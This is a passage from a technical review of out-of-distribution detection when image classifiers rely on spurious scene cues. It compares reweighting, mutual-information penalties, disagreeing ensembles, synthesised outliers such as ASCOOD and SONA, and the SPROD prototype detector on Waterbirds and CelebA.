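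The balanced example at r = 0.9 shows how reweighting could help a detector, assuming the evidence from the bird and the scene is additive. A water scene adds log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 to the log-odds of "waterbird", and a typical waterbird in the earlier Gaussian model adds 4.5. A waterbird on land then has log-odds of 4.5 − 2.2 = 2.3. An empty lake has log-odds of 2.2 if the missing bird contributes nothing, so the classifier is about 90% confident in both cases. After reweighting, the scene contributes log(0.5/0.5) = 0. The log-odds for the waterbird on land rise to 4.5, or 99% confidence, and confidence for the lake falls to 50%.

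Puli and colleagues prove that a classifier trained on the reweighted distribution does at least as well as predicting from class frequencies alone. This holds however strongly the scene correlates with the label at test time, and in either direction. The proof requires that the scene gives no extra information about the label once the classifier has the image. This condition matters for features that depend on both the object and the scene, such as the contrast between a bird and its background. Such a feature can predict the label even in reweighted data, but its relation to the label changes with the correlation between scene and label. If the image also reveals the background, the classifier can correct for it, and Zhang and Ranganath argue that photographs do reveal their backgrounds.

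However, this guarantee covers only images that contain a bird of a known class. Extending it to the empty lake requires arguing that a classifier that copes with any pairing of bird and scene can't be relying on the scene alone. The guarantee still doesn't determine what the classifier does when there is no bird.

### Removing the scene from the features

Reweighting can be enough to remove the scene's effect on the logits, because the last layer can learn to give the scene no weight. But the feature vector may still encode the scene, which can outweigh the few dimensions that differ, as in the earlier example with 512 features.

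For feature-based scores, Zhang and Ranganath therefore train the classifier to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\perp} + \lambda\, I_{\perp}\big(z;\ \varphi(x), y\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\perp}$ is the reweighted classification loss, $\varphi(x)$ is the feature vector and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The mutual information $I$ measures how much the features and the label together reveal about the scene, and it is zero if they reveal nothing. The symbol $\perp$ marks quantities computed under the reweighted distribution.

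The penalty includes the label because features can hide information about the scene that becomes recoverable once the label is known. In an example from Zhang and Ranganath, the core value and the scene value are both uniform between 0 and 1. The encoder computes a single feature by adding them and subtracting 1 if the sum exceeds 1. This feature is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the scene, so it reveals nothing about the scene on its own, but anyone who also knows the core value can recover the scene exactly. If OOD inputs have core values between −1 and 0, half of them get a feature between 0 and 1, inside the ID range. A feature that recorded only the core value would have separated ID from OOD inputs perfectly.

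Reweighting matters because the bird itself predicts the scene in the original data. At r = 0.9 with balanced classes, a feature that identified the bird perfectly would also identify the scene 90% of the time, giving 0.53 bits of mutual information. Penalizing the features' information about the scene on that data would therefore push the encoder to discard information about the bird. After reweighting, the same feature predicts the scene no better than chance, so it incurs no penalty.

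Nobody can compute the mutual information exactly, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. For a simple shortcut such as "water or land", the critic learns to predict the scene from the features and the label, and how well it does so determines the penalty. Because the features keep changing, Zhang and Ranganath retrain the critic after every update of the classifier, which makes training slow. Detection afterwards takes no longer than with an ordinary classifier.

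### What the two changes achieved

The most precise result is for the energy score on Waterbirds at r = 0.7, averaged over four seeds. Reweighting raised the AUROC from 82.1% to 86.9%, each with a standard error of 1.6. Zhang and Ranganath call the improvement statistically significant. If the runs were independent, the difference is about 2.1 times its standard error, which is borderline with four runs each with and without reweighting. Reweighting also helped on three more copies of Waterbirds generated from other seeds, which is more reassuring.

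Reweighting tries to remove the correlation from the training data, so detectors trained on uncorrelated data show roughly how well it can work. Ming and colleagues trained on such data (r = 0.5) and got an AUROC of 88.5% with the energy score, not much above the 86.9% from reweighting, and their detector still accepted 60% of the empty scenes. Zhang and Ranganath report only AUROC for the reweighted detector, so its miss rate at a working threshold is unknown, but there's little reason to expect it to be far below 60%.

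Reweighting improved detection but not accuracy on the known birds, which was 93.1% with ordinary training and 92.9% with reweighting on a test set with evenly mixed scenes. At r = 0.9, accuracy and detection improved together, most clearly on the coloured digits, where accuracy rose from 49% to 76%. Zhang and Ranganath take this as evidence that robustness to the shortcut and good detection go together, which fits the results at the stronger correlation better than those at the weaker one.

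Reweighting improved output-based scores on all three datasets, except for the energy score on the coloured digits. Adding the penalty improved the Mahalanobis score on Waterbirds at both correlation strengths and on CelebA at r = 0.7. On CelebA at r = 0.9, the results varied too much between runs to show a benefit.

The penalty didn't help on the coloured digits either, which Zhang and Ranganath attribute to how the dataset was constructed. The digit matches the class only 75% of the time, so each class contains both zeros and ones. If the encoder records only the digit, as −1 for a zero and +1 for a one, the class made up mostly of zeros has a mean of −0.5, where there are no images. An unknown digit encoded as −0.5 would then look more familiar than any real zero. Colour information can pull each class mean closer to the largest cluster in that class, but the penalty removes that information.

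The penalty can make detection worse when used with the wrong kind of score. With Waterbirds at r = 0.9 and house numbers as the OOD inputs, adding the penalty to reweighting lowered the AUROC of softmax confidence from 96.3% to 69.8%, but raised that of the Mahalanobis score from 98.5% to 100%. Zhang and Ranganath suspect that the penalty makes the classifier harder to optimise, which weakens its predictions. An engineer who wants to use both kinds of score may therefore need to train two classifiers.

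The penalty also left much of the information about the scene in the features. Decision trees that predicted the scene from the features had an AUROC of 0.93 after ordinary training at r = 0.9 and 0.74 after training with the penalty. An AUROC of 0.5 would mean that this information was gone. A stronger penalty might improve detection further, but it could also reduce accuracy more.

A simpler variant of reweighting discards majority images until all groups are the same size, which leaves only a fifth of the data at r = 0.9. On Waterbirds, it matched reweighting for softmax confidence but gave lower accuracy and a worse Mahalanobis score. A simpler variant of the penalty covers only the features' own information about the scene, without the label, and it also did worse than the full penalty.

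### The border of the image as a stand-in

The weights so far require a scene label for every training image. If the object is usually in the centre, the outer border of the image can replace that label. A separate network learns to predict the class from the border alone, and its probabilities serve as $p(y \mid z)$. A waterbird image then gets a high weight if the network predicts "landbird" from its border. On Waterbirds, Zhang and Ranganath found that detection was about as good with the border as with the true scene labels.

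Puli and colleagues had tried the same substitution for classification. They trained on Waterbirds with 90% of the birds against their usual background and tested on data with that pattern reversed. The network that computed the weights received only the pixels outside a central square of 196 by 196, about 23% of each image. On the reversed data, a classifier trained the ordinary way reached 66% accuracy, one trained using NURD with reweighting and the penalty reached 83%, and one trained on data without the correlation reached 90%.

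They also mixed chest X-rays from two hospital collections so that 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one and 90% of the healthy cases from the other. With the area outside the lungs as the stand-in, accuracy on data with this pattern reversed rose from 37% to 61%, a large improvement but only 11 points better than guessing. Scanners leave traces across the whole image, including the lungs, and the area outside the lungs contains only some of them.

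The network that computes the weights must also give calibrated probabilities. If it memorised the training labels, $p(y \mid z)$ would be 1 for every image, and with two balanced classes every weight would be 0.5, which makes weighted training the same as ordinary training. Puli and colleagues guard against this with cross-fitting, in which the network never computes weights for images it was trained on.

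Using the border still requires someone to identify the shortcut, because they have to know that birds are in the centre and that the misleading cue reaches the edge. For hair colour and gender in CelebA, it's hard to see which part of a portrait would reveal the gender without also showing the hair.

### Training across environments

Ming and colleagues had already tried using knowledge of the shortcut in five training methods designed to make classifiers work in new environments. Here are the energy score's AUROCs on spurious OOD inputs, with standard deviations over four runs.

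| Training method | Goal | Waterbirds, r = 0.7 | CelebA, r ≈ 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | low average loss | 81.0 ± 4.5 | 82.0 ± 2.6 |
| IRM (invariant risk minimisation) | one last layer that is optimal in every environment | 81.3 ± 5.2 | 82.7 ± 3.3 |
| REx (risk extrapolation) | similar loss in every environment | 81.3 ± 5.0 | 81.9 ± 3.2 |
| GDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) | low loss in the worst group | 82.9 ± 4.6 | 83.4 ± 3.1 |
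| DANN (domain-adversarial network) | features that don't reveal the environment | 81.1 ± 6.2 | 82.3 ± 9.9 |
| CDANN (conditional version of DANN) | features that don't reveal the environment within a class | 82.1 ± 3.5 | 82.9 ± 4.6 |

None of the five clearly beat ordinary training, and on Waterbirds all of them still accepted more than 70% of the empty scenes. But the experiment was noisy. GDRO's 2.0-point lead over ordinary training on Waterbirds has a standard error of about 3.2, so its true gain could be as large as the 4.7 points from reweighting. Reweighting's lead over GDRO is also uncertain. It is about 4 points with a standard error of 2.8, and the two results come from different laboratories with different copies of the dataset.

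Zhang and Ranganath offer a reason for each failure. IRM and REx are meant for environments that differ in how strongly the shortcut correlates with the label. This experiment instead split the data by the shortcut itself, so one environment contained only water scenes and the other only land scenes. A classifier can identify the environment and use a separate rule for each. With balanced classes at r = 0.9, the best rule for water adds 2.2 to the log-odds of "waterbird" and the best rule for land subtracts 2.2. A classifier that does both is optimal in each environment, so IRM does not penalise it for using the shortcut. If the two environments are equally difficult, their losses are equal, so REx does not penalise it either.

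GDRO should do better, because a classifier that relies on the scene does badly on waterbirds on land, and GDRO minimises that group's loss. This works only if the groups are defined by both label and scene. Ming and colleagues describe such groups, but Zhang and Ranganath say that the code behind the experiment requires every class to appear in each environment, so the groups must have been defined by scene alone. The worst group would then be "all birds on land" or "all birds on water", and the correlation within it would stay the same. Even with the right groups, GDRO stops improving the others once the worst group can't get any better, whereas a detector benefits from high confidence on every kind of known bird.

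DANN penalises features that predict the scene in the original data, so it can discard the bird along with the scene, as described above. CDANN penalises features only for predicting the scene within a class. In theory, this amounts to the same constraint that Zhang and Ranganath impose for feature-based scores, because reweighting changes how common each pairing of bird and scene is, but not what the images in it look like. Features that carry no information about the scene within a class before reweighting therefore carry none afterwards. For output-based scores, Zhang and Ranganath show that this constraint can produce a less robust classifier than reweighting alone. Ming and colleagues tested CDANN only with the energy score, which is output-based, so their result doesn't rule out a benefit for the feature-based Mahalanobis score.

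### Classifiers that disagree on purpose

Another approach trains several classifiers that all fit the training labels but disagree on a second, unlabelled set of images. If one classifier uses the scene, another has to use something else, so nobody needs to name the shortcut.

DivDis, the version in Lee, Yao and Finn's *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), uses one encoder with several output layers, or heads. It pushes the heads' predictions on the unlabelled images towards statistical independence by minimising the mutual information between them. Training the heads only to disagree wouldn't be enough, because a head could look only at the scene and give the opposite answer on the new images. The method then uses a few labels to choose which head to keep. For example, if the training data show cows on grass and camels on sand, one labelled photograph of a cow in the desert is enough to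 tell the animal classifier from the background classifier.

On Waterbirds, DivDis raised accuracy in the worst group by more than 15% when Lee and colleagues tuned it without scene labels. It also works when the shortcut matches the label in every training image. In such settings, DivDis with four labelled images from the new data outperformed two fine-tuning methods that used 128. These results are for classification, not novelty detection. Keeping only one of DivDis's heads also discards the disagreement between heads, which a novelty detector could have used.

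Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, do use it. They note that DivDis doesn't investigate uncertainty, and their own method, D-BAT, keeps the classifiers as an ensemble. The first classifier learns in the ordinary way. The second must fit the same training labels while paying a penalty for agreeing with the first on the unlabelled images. For two classes, the penalty on an image is

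$$-\log\big[\,p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)\,p_2\,\big],$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two classifiers' probabilities of "waterbird". The expression in brackets is the probability that they give different labels if each draws its label at random from its own probabilities.

Suppose an empty lake is among the unlabelled images and the first classifier gives it a 0.99 probability of being "waterbird". The penalty is 3.9 if the second classifier also gives 0.99, and 0.02 if it gives 0.01. Training therefore pushes the second classifier towards a confident "landbird". The two probabilities then average 0.5, so a detector that uses this average flags the lake. The members of an ordinary ensemble would tend to agree about the image.

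Pagliardini and colleagues report that D-BAT improves uncertainty estimates and OOD detection. How much it would help with empty lakes depends on the unlabelled images. If they include empty lakes, D-BAT's penalty acts on them directly. If they contain only birds on unusual scenes, the second classifier may learn to use the bird, but nothing determines its answer when there is no bird. The derivation of D-BAT also assumes that some classifier is right on both the training images and the unlabelled ones, but no known class is right for an empty lake.

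Disagreement can also flag the wrong images. If every waterbird in training was on water, one classifier may rely on the scene and the other on the bird. They will then disagree about a waterbird on land, just as they do about the lake. If the training data include some waterbirds on land, both classifiers have to fit them, which reduces this problem.

### When the shortcut always matches the label

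Reweighting relies on the minority images, and a stronger correlation leaves fewer of them. The last column of the table estimates the resulting loss of precision. It gives the number of equally weighted images that would produce averages as precise as the weighted ones, as a share of the actual number of images. When the classes are balanced, this share is $4r(1-r)$.

| r | Weight of a majority image | Weight of a minority image | Effective share of the data |
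|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 1.67 | 84% |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 5 | 36% |
| 0.95 | 0.53 | 10 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 0.505 | 50 | 4% |
| 1 | 0.5 | no such images | reweighting has no effect |

At r = 1, every image gets the same weight, so the result is ordinary training. Puli and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every scene occurs with every label. One version of their method, NURD, generates images for each pairing of label and scene instead of reweighting existing ones. But if the training set has no waterbirds on land, the generator has no examples of that pairing to learn from. Even on their Waterbirds data, which included such images, classifiers trained on the generated images did no better than chance on real ones.

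With r = 1, a classifier that uses only the scene and one that uses only the bird can fit the training set equally well, so choosing between them requires information beyond the training set. *Diversify and Disambiguate* uses new images and a few labels. *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) uses knowledge of the core features, for data that still contain minority images. It corrupts each image to destroy the object but keep the shortcut, then trains a classifier on the corrupted images to measure how well the shortcut predicts the label. If the corruption destroys all the information in the images, that classifier can predict only from the class frequencies, all weights become 1, and reweighting again has no effect.

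The same paper concludes that robustness to a shortcut always requires additional knowledge, in the form of scene labels, a suitable corruption, or the assumption that an ordinarily trained classifier depends on the shortcut. Some detectors, including one by Zohrabi and colleagues, need no shortcut labels but still rely on assumptions about how the shortcut appears in the data.

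## Can outliers made from the training images teach the difference?

Outliers made from the training images can teach the difference on Waterbirds, where training a classifier to be uncertain about damaged copies of those images raised the AUROC on empty scenes from 77.2% to 97.5%. On CelebA, the AUROC rose only from 82.5% to 86.5%, and the best result came from adding noise to the whole portrait, with no attempt to locate the hair.

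The training set has no images of a lake without a bird, so the method makes them by destroying the bird in training images and leaving the water alone. It then trains the classifier to give both classes a probability of 0.5 on these images. Reweighting can't teach this, because every image it reweights contains a bird. The method also doesn't need scene labels.

Outlier exposure, an older technique, has the same training target but uses unrelated images, such as photographs of cars. The classifier could learn to be uncertain about images with wheels and stay just as confident about an empty lake. Using empty lakes as outliers prevents this. If a classifier just adds the evidence from the bird and the scene, as in the earlier examples, it can give a probability of 0.5 to both empty lakes and empty forests only by ignoring the scene.

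A deep network could instead use the scene only when a bird is present. It would then be uncertain about the empty lake but might still label a waterbird on land "landbird". So this training could fix the novelty detector without removing the classifier's shortcut.

### Damaging the bird

ASCOOD, the method behind the figures above, comes from *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*. It uses the classifier's own gradient to guess where the bird is. For a training image $x$ with correct class $c$, it computes

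$$G = \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x},$$

which measures how strongly each colour value of each pixel affects the logit of the correct class. It keeps the entries with the largest absolute values (10% of them on Waterbirds) and sets the rest to zero. This gives $G_{\text{inv}}$, and the outlier is

$$x' = x + \alpha\, G_{\text{inv}}.$$

A large step size $\alpha$ overwrites the selected pixels with a meaningless pattern. If those pixels are on the bird, this damages the bird and leaves the lake intact.

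Subtracting the gradient would also damage the bird, but it would lower the logit of the correct class. The classifier would already have low confidence on the resulting image, so it would learn little from it. Adding the gradient raises the logit, at least for small steps, so the classifier can still label the outlier "waterbird" with high confidence even if it contains no recognisable bird.

The comparison between adding and subtracting the gradient comes from other datasets, where the task is to flag car or aircraft models left out of training. Adding the gradient gave an AUROC of 91.9% on cars and 89.8% on aircraft, while subtracting it gave 86.3% and 83.6%.

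A small step along a function's gradient increases the function, so the later explanation of the method is correct. An earlier account, *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection* (Regmi, 2024), wrongly claimed that adding the gradient lowers the logit. Regmi also conceded that the altered image may still contain some of the bird.

### Training on the damaged images

The classifier trains on each image and its outlier together. The loss is

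$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(x, y) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}(x'),$$

where the first term is the usual cross-entropy and the second measures how far the probabilities on the outlier are from uniform. With $C$ classes, *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* gives the pull of the two terms on the logits of class $k$, before weighting by $\lambda$, as

$$p_k - y_k \quad\text{and}\quad p'_k - \tfrac{1}{C}.$$

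Here $p_k$ and $p'_k$ are the probabilities on the original and the outlier, and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise.

Overconfidence makes the original image's pull too weak relative to the outlier's. If the classifier gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.99 on both images, the original pulls with a strength of 0.01 and the outlier with 0.49. At 0.7 on both, the strengths are 0.3 and 0.2. The original should pull harder, because the classifier has to learn what a waterbird looks like before its gradient can locate one.

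(The paper's formula for the second term doesn't match its stated derivative, which belongs to the same divergence with its two arguments swapped. For an outlier with a confidence of 0.9997, the swapped version pulls with a strength of 0.5 and the printed one with only 0.002. Anyone reimplementing the method from the formula should use the swapped version.)

ASCOOD limits overconfidence by standardising the features. For each image, it subtracts the average of the $m$ features, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies by a constant $\sigma$. Every feature vector then has the same length, $\sigma\sqrt{m-1}$. With 512 features and $\sigma = 0.5$, the length is 11.3. The network can no longer become more confident by making the features larger, although it can still do so by increasing the weights of the last layer.

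### Results on empty scenes and bald men

Both experiments fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The correlation strength was about 0.9 on Waterbirds and 0.8 on CelebA. CIDER, included for comparison, trains the model to cluster the features of each class tightly.

| Training | Score | Waterbirds, FPR95 / AUROC | CelebA, FPR95 / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | softmax confidence | 60.4 / 77.2 | 56.0 / 82.5 |
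| CIDER | its own feature-based score | 49.3 / 84.6 | 50.4 / 85.4 |
| Outlier exposure with car images | probably ODIN | 33.3 / 92.6 | 100 / 70.2 |
| ASCOOD | softmax confidence | 24.1 / 90.8 | 49.6 / 83.3 |
| ASCOOD | ODIN | 11.4 / 97.5 | 42.6 / 86.5 |

FPR95 may be defined differently here than in earlier sections. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* explains a lower FPR95 as fewer ID images mistaken for OOD ones. Taken literally, this makes FPR95 the share of ID images flagged when the threshold is set to flag 95% of OOD inputs. ASCOOD would then have to flag 11.4% of the birds to catch 95% of the empty scenes. The same caution applies to the FPR95 of 93.6% quoted earlier for the single-layer Mahalanobis score. AUROC means the same thing under both definitions, so it is safer to compare across papers.

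This reading would also explain how outlier exposure can have an FPR95 of exactly 100% on CelebA despite an AUROC of 70.2%. If more than 5% of the bald men get a confidence that the computer rounds to 1, no threshold can flag 95% of them without flagging everyone.

The car images probably didn't cause that result. The supplement lists the other outlier-exposure results on these datasets under ODIN, and Regmi found that ODIN also has an FPR95 of 100% on CelebA after ordinary training, with an AUROC of 71.2%. Outlier exposure therefore made little difference there. On Waterbirds, it raised the AUROC well above its level after ordinary training, even though few car photographs show lakes. The classifier may have learned something general about images without birds, so unrelated outliers are more useful than the argument about wheels implies.

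ODIN accounts for part of ASCOOD's lead. When both classifiers use softmax confidence as the score, ASCOOD's training lowers the FPR95 on Waterbirds from 60.4% to 24.1%, about three quarters of the total improvement. On CelebA, the same comparison gives an AUROC gain of only 0.8 points. ASCOOD with ODIN leads CIDER on CelebA by 1.1 points of AUROC, but each average has a standard deviation of 0.9. Its eight-point lead in FPR95 is also uncertain, because CIDER's FPR95 varies by 5 points between runs.

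The damage to the images matters. In a control experiment on Waterbirds, Regmi used unaltered training images as the outliers and got an AUROC of 79.0%, barely better than ordinary training.

Accuracy on the known classes hardly changed, falling from 93.72% to 93.59% on Waterbirds and from 96.72% to 96.58% on CelebA. If the classifier had stopped relying on the scene, it would probably label more waterbirds on land correctly, which would raise overall accuracy on an evenly mixed test set. These averages don't separate the groups, but they are consistent with a network that still uses the scene when a bird is present.

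The good results also depend on tuning. Fixing the step size at 10 gives an FPR95 of 35.7% on Waterbirds, and changing one other setting by a factor of five gives 34% or 52%, depending on the direction. The published configuration has the lowest FPR95 in each comparison. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* also tunes ODIN's perturbation on a validation set of OOD images, as is standard in the OpenOOD toolkit. An engineer with no examples of empty lakes would have to choose the settings some other way, and might get noticeably worse results. Detectors that leave a pretrained network unchanged avoid this kind of training.

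The car and aircraft tests are closer to the boat on the lake, because the OOD images show a new object in a familiar kind of picture. ASCOOD raised the AUROC from 87.1% to 91.9% with 46 of 196 car models held out, and from 80.5% to 89.8% with 10 of 100 aircraft models held out. The FPR95 remained above 40% on both. The held-out cars and aircraft resemble the known ones far more than a boat resembles a duck, so the figures probably understate how well ASCOOD would detect boats.

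### Which pixels does the classifier pick?

ASCOOD chooses which parts of an image to scramble by using gradients from the classifier it is meant to correct. If the classifier recognises waterbirds by the water, the gradients will be largest on the water. ASCOOD would then scramble the lake, leave the duck intact, and train the classifier to be uncertain about a duck without a lake. The detector might flag waterbirds on land and accept empty lakes, the opposite of what it should do.

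Adding the gradient might offset some of this. A step along the gradient exaggerates whatever features the classifier uses, so if it uses water, the loss penalises confidence based on exaggerated water. But the step also exaggerates bird features if the classifier uses those, so it's unclear how much this helps.

High training accuracy doesn't show that a classifier has learned to use the bird, since the scene alone gives about 90% accuracy on training images with r = 0.9. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* acknowledges that the gradient is unreliable early in training, so it starts with a step size of 300 and lowers it to 30. This schedule gave an FPR95 of 11.4% on Waterbirds, compared with 15.9% for the best fixed step size. It helps while the classifier is still learning, but it can't correct a classifier that has already come to rely on the water.

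The best evidence comes from a variant that shuffles pixels instead of adding the gradient. One version shuffles the pixels that the gradient selects, and the other shuffles the same number of randomly chosen pixels. These are the FPR95 values on empty scenes:

| Share of pixels shuffled | Selected by the gradient | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.2 | 19.5 |
| 10% | 14.8 | 24.3 |
| 20% | 20.9 | 30.2 |
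| 30% | 28.0 | 32.4 |
| 100% | 45.2 | 45.2 |

Selecting pixels by gradient works better than selecting them at random whenever less than 100% of the pixels are shuffled, so the gradient must carry some information about which pixels matter. It probably doesn't select mainly water pixels, because shuffling those should do worse than shuffling random ones. But random shuffling achieves most of the improvement. With 5% of the pixels shuffled, the AUROC is 96.5% for random pixels and 97.4% for selected ones.

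This weakens the circularity objection, because ASCOOD would still work fairly well on Waterbirds if the gradient were uninformative. It also weakens the explanation that the method works by erasing the bird, since moving a random 5% of the pixels leaves most of the bird intact. The classifier can't simply have learned to spot speckled images, because the empty scenes in the test have no speckles. Perhaps scattered damage spoils fine details such as feathers more than the broad colours of a lake. That would fit the poor result from shuffling all the pixels, which destroys the lake too.

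Changing the size of the mask gives similar results. With the usual step-size schedule, keeping 1%, 10%, 30% or all of the gradient gives an FPR95 of 14.5%, 11.4%, 11.7% or 13.9%, respectively. The paper attributes this to gradients being larger on the bird, so that a full gradient still mostly damages the bird. Another explanation, suggested by the shuffling results, is that the exact location of the damage isn't very important.

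The published CelebA result, an AUROC of 86.5%, came from adding Gaussian noise to the whole image, without using the gradient. Adding the gradient gave 84.1%, and shuffling the pixels it selects gave 85.4%. On Waterbirds, whole-image noise was much worse, and no noise level tested gave an AUROC above 91.7%. So the same method doesn't suit both datasets, and the CelebA result isn't evidence that the classifier can find hair.

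These experiments may understate how severe the circularity problem can be, for two reasons. The network started from ImageNet weights, which already distinguish many kinds of bird, so its gradients may have fallen on birds from the start. Both datasets also include minority images, without which nothing in the labels would push the gradient from the lake to the bird. Waterbirds allows a direct test because its birds are pasted cut-outs with known outlines, so one could measure what share of the selected pixels falls inside the outline as r approaches 1.

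### Other ways to find the object

*Key Feature Replacement of In-Distribution Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) introduced KIRBY, an earlier method. It uses class activation maps, which show how much each region of an image contributes to a class's logit. KIRBY erases the region that contributes most and fills the hole by inpainting, which extends the surrounding picture into it. If the map highlights the duck, the result should look much like a real empty lake, without ASCOOD's artificial pattern.

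KIRBY makes one outlier per training image. It outperformed outlier exposure on CIFAR-100, even though outlier exposure used a much larger set of natural photographs. But the map comes from a classifier, so the circularity objection applies here too. KIRBY is also more vulnerable to errors in the map, because inpainting doesn't exaggerate the evidence the classifier relies on.

*BackMix* (2025) combines the foreground of one image with the backgrounds of others, without segmentation labels that mark the object. It is designed for open-set recognition, in which a classifier must label known classes and reject unknown ones. Putting a duck from a lake into a forest creates the kind of minority image that reweighting needs. In principle, this could work even when the original training set has no such images, as long as the method separates the duck from the lake correctly.

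*BackMix* also treats backgrounds unrelated to the class as known outliers. These backgrounds affect training through global average pooling, which averages a network's features over all positions in the image. A large stretch of water can therefore contribute more to the final features than a small duck.

A third approach takes the decision away from the classifier. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, present SONA, which uses Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. They partly cover a training image with noise, then have the model remove it. At each step, the model predicts the noise once with the image's label as a prompt and once without, and SONA takes the difference:

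$$\psi(z_t, c) = \epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t).$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy image in the model's internal representation, $c$ is the label and $\epsilon$ is the predicted noise. SONA treats regions where the label changes the prediction a lot as the object, and regions where the label hardly changes it as the background. It then steers the model away from the old label in the object region, preserves the background, and adds a new object from a different label. For example, it replaces a barn with an airliner.

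Yoon and colleagues tested SONA on a ResNet-18 with 200 ImageNet classes as the known ones and five random seeds. On OOD classes that resemble the known ones, SONA had an AUROC of 88.4%, compared with 84.8% for outlier exposure with real images and 83.3% for softmax confidence after ordinary training. Accuracy on the known classes was slightly higher than with ordinary training. SONA's AUROC was only 84.6% without the part of the guidance that preserves the background. This supports the idea that outliers should share the background of the training images, although the test didn't involve a planted shortcut.

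| Method | How it finds the object | What the outlier shows | What it needs from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | doesn't look for it | an unrelated scene and object | a collection of other images |
| KIRBY | class activation map | the background, with the gap filled in | an inpainting method |
| *BackMix* | separates foreground and background without segmentation labels | a background unrelated to the class | no segmentation labels |
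| ASCOOD | gradient of the correct logit | the background and a damaged object | no outlier images, but tuning uses OOD examples |
| SONA | effect of the label on a diffusion model | a similar background and a new object | Stable Diffusion and names of other classes |

SONA avoids the original circularity, because a shortcut in the classifier's training set can't change Stable Diffusion's weights. The names of other classes don't seem to be a serious obstacle either, since the AUROC was still 87.3% with prompts drawn from LAION, a large collection of captioned web images. But Stable Diffusion learned its own associations from captioned images. Many pictures of ducks include water, so the label "duck" may also change the noise prediction over the lake. SONA might then remove some of the lake that the outlier is supposed to keep.

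SONA adds a new object, so its outliers resemble the boat on the lake, while KIRBY's are closer to the empty lake. A classifier trained on only one kind may not learn to flag the other.

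## Do pretrained features and finer reference points help?

With a frozen pretrained encoder, a simple distance score can flag about 95% of the empty scenes in Waterbirds, but it misses about 94% of the bald men in CelebA. Even the Waterbirds result depends heavily on the choice of encoder.

It also requires much less than the training methods described so far. It needs only the labelled training images and an encoder trained on other data, without any outliers or scene labels.

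### Why leave the encoder alone?

An encoder learns features that lower the training loss. On ImageNet, water is a weak clue to the class because it appears behind ducks, sharks, canoes and lighthouses. To tell these apart, the encoder needs features that respond to the objects themselves. Those features should also differ between a lake with a duck and a lake with nothing on it.

Fine-tuning on Waterbirds instead strengthens features that describe the scene, because at r = 0.9 the scene gives the right label for nine images out of ten. It doesn't strengthen a feature that only registers the presence of a bird. Fine-tuning can harm a distance score by erasing that feature, or by amplifying the scene features until every other difference is small by comparison.

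Zohrabi and colleagues compared frozen and fine-tuned versions of ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, at r = 0.5 and r = 0.9. Fine-tuning generally made empty scenes harder to detect, more so with feature-based scores than with output-based ones. Raising r also generally made detection worse, mainly for output-based scores. ResNet-18 did almost as well as ResNet-50.

They didn't test why fine-tuning hurts. If it also hurts at r = 0.5, as their summary suggests, the shortcut can't fully explain the harm, because the scene doesn't predict the label there. Losing features that detect birds would explain the harm at both correlation strengths.

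Output-based scores still depend on a last layer trained on the biased labels, so freezing the encoder doesn't protect them in the same way. That could explain why softmax confidence accepted many more empty scenes than nearest neighbours did with the same frozen ResNet-50.

### From one reference point per class to several

A simple distance score uses one reference point per class, the average of that class's training features. If 90% of the waterbirds are on water, that average lies close to the waterbirds on water and far from those on land. Zohrabi and colleagues' detector, SPROD, is meant to give the waterbirds on land a separate reference point without labels identifying them.

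The method first scales the feature vector $h_i$ of each training image to length one, $z_i = h_i/\lVert h_i \rVert$, and then proceeds in three stages.

1. SPROD averages the scaled vectors of all training images in a class to get a single reference point for that class.
2. It assigns every training image to the class with the nearest reference point. It then splits each class into the images that this rule classifies correctly and those that it assigns to each wrong class, and averages every set separately. A class can end up with as many reference points as there are classes.
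3. It moves each image to the nearest reference point of its own class and computes the averages again.

A new input's familiarity score is its distance to the nearest of all these points, with a minus sign:

$$S(x) = -\min_p \lVert z(x) - p \rVert.$$

The second stage assumes that an image ends up with the wrong class because it has that class's shortcut. *Just Train Twice* similarly uses misclassified training images to find the examples a classifier should learn from more.

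### An empty lake at (0, 2)

Suppose that the encoder produces only two features, one for the bird and one for the scene. Waterbirds are at (1, 2) on water and at (1, −2) on land, landbirds are at (−1, −2) on land and at (−1, 2) on water, and a tenth of each class is in the unusual scene. An empty lake has the usual value for water but a bird value of zero, so it is at (0, 2). (The example leaves out the scaling to length one.)

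The two class averages are (1, 1.6) and (−1, −1.6).

| Input | Distance to the nearest class average | Distance to the nearest group average |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water, landbird on land | 0.40 | 0 |
| Waterbird on land, landbird on water | 2.04 | 0 |
| Empty lake | 1.08 | 1 |

With one reference point per class, a threshold that accepts 95% of the birds must accept at least half of the minority birds. The threshold must therefore be 2.04, and the empty lake, at a distance of 1.08, easily passes.

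A waterbird on land is 3.6 from the waterbird average but 2.04 from the landbird average. The first stage therefore misclassifies it, and the second stage gives waterbirds on land their own reference point. Landbirds on water are also misclassified and get their own reference point, after which every bird is at distance 0 and the lake is at distance 1.

Real groups are spread out. The detector rejects this lake if at least 95% of the birds are less than 1 away from their nearest reference point. For round Gaussian groups in two dimensions, that requires a standard deviation below about 0.41 in each direction.

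The third stage matters for less clear-cut images. A waterbird on marshy ground at (1, −0.5) is slightly closer to the waterbird average than to the landbird average, so the second stage groups it with the waterbirds on water. But it is 2.5 from that group's typical position and only 1.5 from that of the waterbirds on land. The third stage moves it to the waterbirds on land, so it no longer shifts the majority's reference point towards land.

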